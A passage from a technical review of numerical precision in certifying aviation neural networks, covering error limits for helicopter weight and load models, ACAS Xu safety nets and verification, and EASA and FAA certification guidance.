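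Their alternative is to let the outputs on the target hardware differ from the trained model's by a limited amount. If the largest acceptable error is 1.0 and the trained model's largest error is 0.55, the limit is about 0.44. The developers calculate a limit for each measure of quality and apply the strictest. Valot and colleagues tried this on two models for helicopters, one that estimates the aircraft's weight and one that estimates mechanical loads. The table gives the largest difference from the trained model on the test data.

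| Arithmetic on the target | Weight model (limit 0.008) | Load model (limit 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| Float32 on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| Float16 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| Bfloat16 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The paper lists bfloat16 as failing on both models, although 0.01 is below the limit of 0.015. But both limits are too high. They come from R², which depends on the mean squared error, and the formula for how much that error can grow uses the average signed error instead of the average absolute error. Suppose a model's errors on two samples are 1 and −1, and the target hardware changes them to 1 + ε and −1 − ε. The average signed error is zero, so the formula allows for growth of only ε², while the mean squared error grows by 2ε + ε². With the corrected formula, the published figures give a limit of about 0.003 for each model. Float32 still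 passes by a factor of several thousand, bfloat16 fails on both models, and float16 is now close to the limit on the weight model.

These differences were measured on 4,288 and 2,000 samples, so they do not bound the difference on other inputs. Valot and colleagues suggest that future research might provide a sound proof of the limit. A deviation bound like Murray's could do this for the load model, whose only activation function is ReLU. The trained and embedded models both run in float32, so if each lies within D of the real-valued function, they differ by at most 2D. The weight model is a type of recurrent network that normally uses sigmoid and tanh, and a bound like Murray's does not cover those functions.

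ACAS Xu permits a different approach because its networks compress a lookup table, which can serve as the specification. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022) bases its argument for certifying ACAS Xu on the working group's draft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which stored table entries override the network wherever it might disagree with the table. An earlier study of this design divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes, used verifiers to check each one, and put those that failed into the stored table.

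Such a proof covers all inputs in a box, but only for the arithmetic the verifier targets. DeepPoly, the first tool the study applied, is among the tools that missed precision-dependent behaviour in tests by Szász and colleagues. Christensen and colleagues instead ran networks for two simplified systems on every point of a grid. Their best networks reproduced at least 97% of the data, and the stored table corrects the rest. Running the networks includes their rounding errors but does not check inputs between grid points. The results also apply to an aircraft only if the flight computer gives the same answers, which is least certain where two pieces of advice have nearly equal scores.

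Under EASA's guidance, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, developers must document every conversion between training and operation and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. If the platform that runs the model changes after approval, they must analyse which objectives to reassess, and the earlier certification does not automatically carry over. A move to another processor or to bfloat16 would therefore require this analysis whatever certificate the developers hold. A float32 certificate that covers every order could shorten the analysis for a new processor, while one that covers a single kernel would probably require a new proof.

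The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works from individual applications. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a function of low criticality. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft standard emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed system. The FAA expects evidence about the deployed system, including how much its output changes when its input does, which is close to asking for robustness of the executed network.

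Bezzecchi and colleagues gave mid-2026 as the date for the standard's first release. EUROCAE has announced an open consultation on the standard, which Christensen and colleagues still called forthcoming in August 2026. The first release is to cover only assurance levels C and D, which apply to functions whose failure would have major or minor consequences. The working group has not agreed on guidance for the more critical levels A and B. Christensen and colleagues warn that incorrect advice from a collision avoidance system could be catastrophic, so the first release would probably not cover ACAS Xu.
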